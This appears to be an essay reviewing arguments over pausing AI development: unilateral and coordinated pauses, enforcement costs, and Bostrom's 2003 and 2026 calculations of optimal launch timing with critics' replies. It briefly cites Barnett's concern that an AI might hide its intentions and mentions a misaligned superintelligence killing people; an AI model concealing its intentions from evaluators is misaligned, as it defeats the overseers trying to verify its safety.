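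The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its most advanced training, and perhaps its smaller-scale capability research, and move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a common definition, and adapt it as others joined. If nobody followed, it would resume training.

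Pausing is much easier to justify if a company can restart later. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley imagines a company that sees about an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds the technology quickly, and about a 60% chance if a rival does. Suppose that a general pause would raise the chance to 95%. Stopping for good would then be worthwhile only if the company had at least a 57% chance of setting off a general pause. If it could resume, and the lost time only lowered its own chance of a good outcome from 80% to 77%, a 17% chance of setting off a general pause would be enough.

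Such a company would still have to decide whether its rivals were following. Irving raises this problem against the alternative, in which each company promises to pause if the others do, because companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. But his own plan has the same problem, since the company needs the same evidence to know when to resume. An outside evaluator with access to several companies would help with either plan.

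Prominent campaigners mostly want a coordinated pause rather than one country stopping alone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known supporter of a pause, who wants major powers to declare that they are willing to halt, with enough of them joining that none falls behind by agreeing. It also quotes David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the US and China, and then the rest of the world. He says he focuses on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down.

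### The price of enforcement

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom compares a pause by the frontrunner while it still leads, a moratorium by one government and an international prohibition. The frontrunner's pause needs no enforcement, but it has to end when rivals catch up, which may take only weeks. A US moratorium would keep American companies from overtaking one another, so it could last for part of the longer US lead over China. Only an international prohibition could last as long as Lifland wants, and it would need inspections in any country with enough chips to break it.

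Such a ban might also never end. In *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause*, Barnett (2023) estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. A temporary ban could turn into a lasting one, as when Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. Rules could also become so strict that they amounted to a ban. If a law required developers to prove that a system was safe, Barnett doubted they could do so within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions. A growing compute overhang would make governments even more reluctant to lift a ban.

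Barnett thought that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He compared AI with tax havens, which survive because each one gains so much by refusing to cooperate with other countries. He also estimated that about 10²⁴ calculations might eventually be enough to train an AI of human ability. That much computation cost only around $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, falling prices could cancel out the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms would lower the cost further, and preventing them would require policing what researchers publish.

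Belrose went further and opposed even a global pause that worked. She argued that the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent worldwide tyranny too likely, and she counts such tyranny as an existential catastrophe. She also feared war, since countries that had paused would be tempted to attack those that hadn't.

One critic who commented on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* agreed with Belrose that nobody could monitor or enforce an immediate pause, and that a single company or country announcing a halt would not be credible without assurances. Those are good reasons to set up monitoring before a pause begins, but they aren't objections to a treaty that includes monitoring. To oppose such a treaty, Belrose has to rely mainly on her fear of tyranny.

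Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, thinks people worry far too much about a pause that never ends (KatjaGrace 2026, *Live disagreements with people around me*). She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, society is unlikely to forget about it. She compares the worriers to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, replies in effect that progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that if a pause broke that momentum, AI would probably enter a long winter.

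That may be so, but such a winter would also shrink the compute overhang, so critics can't argue that the same pause is likely to cause both a winter and a large overhang.

Barnett accepted that an AI catastrophe could be worse than a police state, and said he would agree to a police state if a catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of that, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. The incidents of 2026 make that understanding less reassuring, though they don't show that a catastrophe is imminent. His argument that a ban would require a police state also applies to a time when almost anyone could afford to train dangerous AI. While training it still takes enormous data centres, inspectors can watch those instead of the population. Each further year of a ban would make such inspection harder, which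 is a problem for anyone who, like Lifland, thinks making AI safe will take many years.

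## Lost lives and lost value: Bostrom's calculations of 2003 and 2026

Even if every country joined a pause and no overhang built up, the pause would still postpone whatever good advanced AI could do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has twice tried to calculate the losses from such a delay. In 2003, he counted possible future people and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In 2026, he counted only people alive now and found that fairly short delays are usually best, even when the danger is great.

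The two results rest on different moral views. On the *impersonal view*, possible future people count, so failing to create good lives is a loss. On the *person-affecting view*, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway count. Extinction is then bad because it kills billions of people, not because it prevents future generations from existing.

### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and, by his estimate, about 10¹³ stars. A very advanced civilisation might use each star to power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling these stars loses 10³⁸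 potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

Anyone who doubts that a simulated mind would be a person can use Bostrom's more cautious figure. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, although the paper's title makes it easy to cite as an argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically speed up or delay the settlement of space by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it. One extra percentage point of existential risk loses as much on average. By the same arithmetic, a century's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in ten million.

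Bostrom found no such simple answer for the person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to see the stars settled, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, making it a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But new medicine might keep some of them alive long enough to benefit, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1%. Those people would gain enormously, but they could miss out by dying of old age as well as in a catastrophe, so speed would matter alongside safety.

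### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, have compared building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom's 2026 paper argues that a risky heart operation is a better comparison, because about 170,000 people already die every day, or 62 million a year.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence went well, it might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, then launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

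That threshold applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. It gives no reason to launch today if the risk will be lower in ten years, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. In his basic model, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀, and safety work reduces it by a fraction *g* each year. Written as a continuous rate, that is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The best time to wait is

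t∗ = (1/r) × ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number.

Each year of waiting exposes people to a 2.5% risk of dying before the launch, but it also makes the launch safer. Waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), and *t*∗ is the time it takes to fall to that level.

Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If safety work reduces it by 10% a year, people should wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of about 19%. If safety work reduces it by 50% a year, they should wait 3.9 years, because the risk soon falls to about 3%. At 1% a year, they should launch immediately, since too many of them would die before the launch became much safer. Long waits are best only if the starting risk is high and safety work is neither very fast nor very slow.

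This last result is sensitive to assumptions about discounting and quality of life. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice under Bostrom's formula for that case is to wait 29 years instead of launching immediately, because distant centuries of life then count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best again. In the 10% case, discounting lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, and the better quality of life then shortens it to 6.7.

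Bostrom also allows for risk aversion, since few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. With a level of risk aversion typical in health economics, the last of those waits rises from 6.7 years to a little over eight. Estimates of risk aversion presumably reflect choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they apply to lives of 1,400 years. In his post introducing the paper, Bostrom recommends not fixating on the specific numbers.

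### Hurry first, pause later

The basic model assumes that safety work always reduces risk at the same rate. Bostrom expects this work to speed up once the finished system exists, so he also models very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then slower progress as the easier problems run out.

Suppose that a finished system has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 90% a year for three months, then 50% a year for a year, and 10% a year after that. After 15 months the risk is 14%. Once progress slows to 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 19%, so the best time to launch is at 15 months.

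In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is also worth speeding up the work before the pause, so that the most productive period for safety research comes sooner. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. The best plan then has no fixed launch date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

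The value of this advice depends on how likely a pause at the end is. The pause in the example lasts 15 months, far longer than one leading American company's usual lead over another. If competition forced a launch as soon as the system was ready, the risk would be 50% instead of 14%, and hurrying earlier would have left less time for other precautions. Bostrom says his models don't on their own support any particular policy.

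### If future people count

Bostrom planned to calculate the best timing on the impersonal view too, but left it for future work. The rough calculation below uses the same assumptions, but its results are not his.

If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay depends on what waiting loses. If the only harm from waiting is lost stars, each year of delay loses a billionth of a billion-year future. Waiting is then worthwhile for about 170 years, until the risk of the launch is about one in 100 million.

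Humanity might also die out from other causes before superintelligence is launched. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year and a successful superintelligence would remove it, the best wait falls to about 38 years, with a launch risk of just under 1%. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that works the same way. In that model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would improve humanity's chances exactly as much as another year of other dangers would reduce them.

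The table compares the two views for a starting risk of 50%. The calculation for the impersonal view includes the 0.1% yearly risk from other causes.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Wait, person-affecting view | Risk at launch | Wait, impersonal view | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 64 years | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 38 years | 0.9% |
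| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 8.4 years | 0.1% |

Most of the difference comes from which deaths count as a cost of waiting. On the person-affecting view, 2.5% of the beneficiaries die of ordinary causes every year. On the impersonal view, other people will replace them, and only extinction is a permanent loss. The choice between the views matters most if safety work reduces the risk slowly. If safety work halves the risk every year, even people who disagree completely about future generations would launch advanced AI less than five years apart.

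Many of the paper's critics think that leaving out future people decides the answer in advance. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the omission especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to the far future. Bostrom says he is only exploring one perspective, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while others act on them.

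Bostrom has replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but that it may be part of a sensible outlook and he wants to know what follows from it. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but a government can put its own citizens first and still care whether humanity survives.

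Even a little of that concern can justify a much longer wait. One critic considered the case where people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example where the risk falls by 10% a year, they could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the launch risk would drop from 19% to about 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly around the best launch date, so a long extra wait reduces it surprisingly little for existing people.

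Another critic imagined a deal that certainly kills 97% of humanity and gives the other 3% very long lives. In Bostrom's simplest model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet nearly everyone would find it monstrous. For anyone who cares about posterity, the deal is even better than the gamble, because it leaves survivors. Bostrom answered that life expectancy rises if the risk is below the 97% threshold, but that this doesn't make the risk acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead. The first answer is fair, but it means that nobody should cite the threshold as a level of risk worth taking.

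On the impersonal view, speed can also be worth less than it seems. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks what happens if all progress moves forward by a year. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, it skips a year at today's quality of life and gains one at the much higher final quality. But if progress itself brings about the end, perhaps through a technology that inevitably destroys its inventors, the end also comes a year earlier, so humanity loses a year and gains nothing.

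The lost stars in *Astronomical Waste* belong to the first case, since they burn on a schedule nobody can change, while a catastrophe caused by AI belongs to the second. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, and he isn't against progress. If the final years would be ten times as good as today's, faster progress would be worthwhile on average if there were more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. His argument also concerns all kinds of progress at once, whereas a pause on AI holds back one technology while medicine and safety research continue.

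### How much depends on longer lives

The short waits Bostrom calculates depend heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy and didn't otherwise improve life, launching it immediately would be better than never launching it only if the risk was below 33%. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait would be about 20 years if the risk fell by 10% a year, and 74 years if it fell by 1%.

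In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He asks how large a one-time risk of extinction a society should accept for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, the society should accept a risk of up to about 35%. Economists often assume, more cautiously, that no amount of money can raise well-being above a certain ceiling, in which case the limit is only 4.9%. Even infinite income would raise that limit to only 7.1%.

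If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the highest acceptable risk of extinction under the cautious assumption would rise from 4.9% to 29%. In Jones's model, extra years of life keep their value but extra income doesn't. Wealth alone is therefore a poor reason to accept much risk of extinction, and the case for speed depends largely on medicine.

Jones also finds that giving more weight to the distant future can raise the limit above 90% if AI halves the death rate. This is compatible with *Astronomical Waste* because he compares AI now with no AI ever. Under his assumptions, lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, so never having AI would mean a far smaller future population. If society could deploy the same AI later and more safely, the larger future population would be a reason to wait.

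Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds such a delay to Jones's simpler model, in which society runs the AI for a time and then shuts it down. He considers a six-month pause that makes the AI 5% or 10% less dangerous per year of use. The pause is worthwhile only if extra income keeps its value fairly well and either the safety gain is the larger one or the discount rate is low. It raises the value of the future by about 3% in the best case, and lowers it by up to about 0.4% in the cases where it isn't worthwhile. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but in 2025 he reported an error in the code for that calculation. The corrected version found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

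These models leave out longer lives, so they can't settle Bostrom's question. His critics doubt that everyone would get the new treatments, and some fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. Bostrom's model could also overstate the danger, since, as he notes, a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

Critics also complain that Bostrom gives too little attention to other ways of extending life. He agrees that an effective anti-ageing treatment would justify a longer wait, but he expects medical progress without superintelligence to be slow. If ordinary medicine could raise life expectancy to 400 years, the wait in the 10% example would increase from 9.4 years to about 32. Research on ageing would therefore make a pause easier for existing people to accept.

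### Who gets to take the risk

Häggström criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Nobody could opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone, the way a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but doesn't demand that everyone agree, because that would amount to a ban.

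Bostrom has told critics that the decision will probably not come from a fully legitimate process, so it may be more useful to ask how people can nudge it in a better direction. That prediction may be realistic, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question about what developers owe the people whose lives they would risk.

Consent matters all the more because the best launch date varies so much between people. In the 10% example, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch after about four months, when the risk is 48%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Bostrom thinks a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

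Bostrom rejects the idea that a person who has reached 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. In one study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The patients clearly valued the time they had left, but the researchers didn't ask whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives for more of it. Bostrom accepts that many old people would want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he expects younger people's wish to save their parents and grandparents to roughly offset this.
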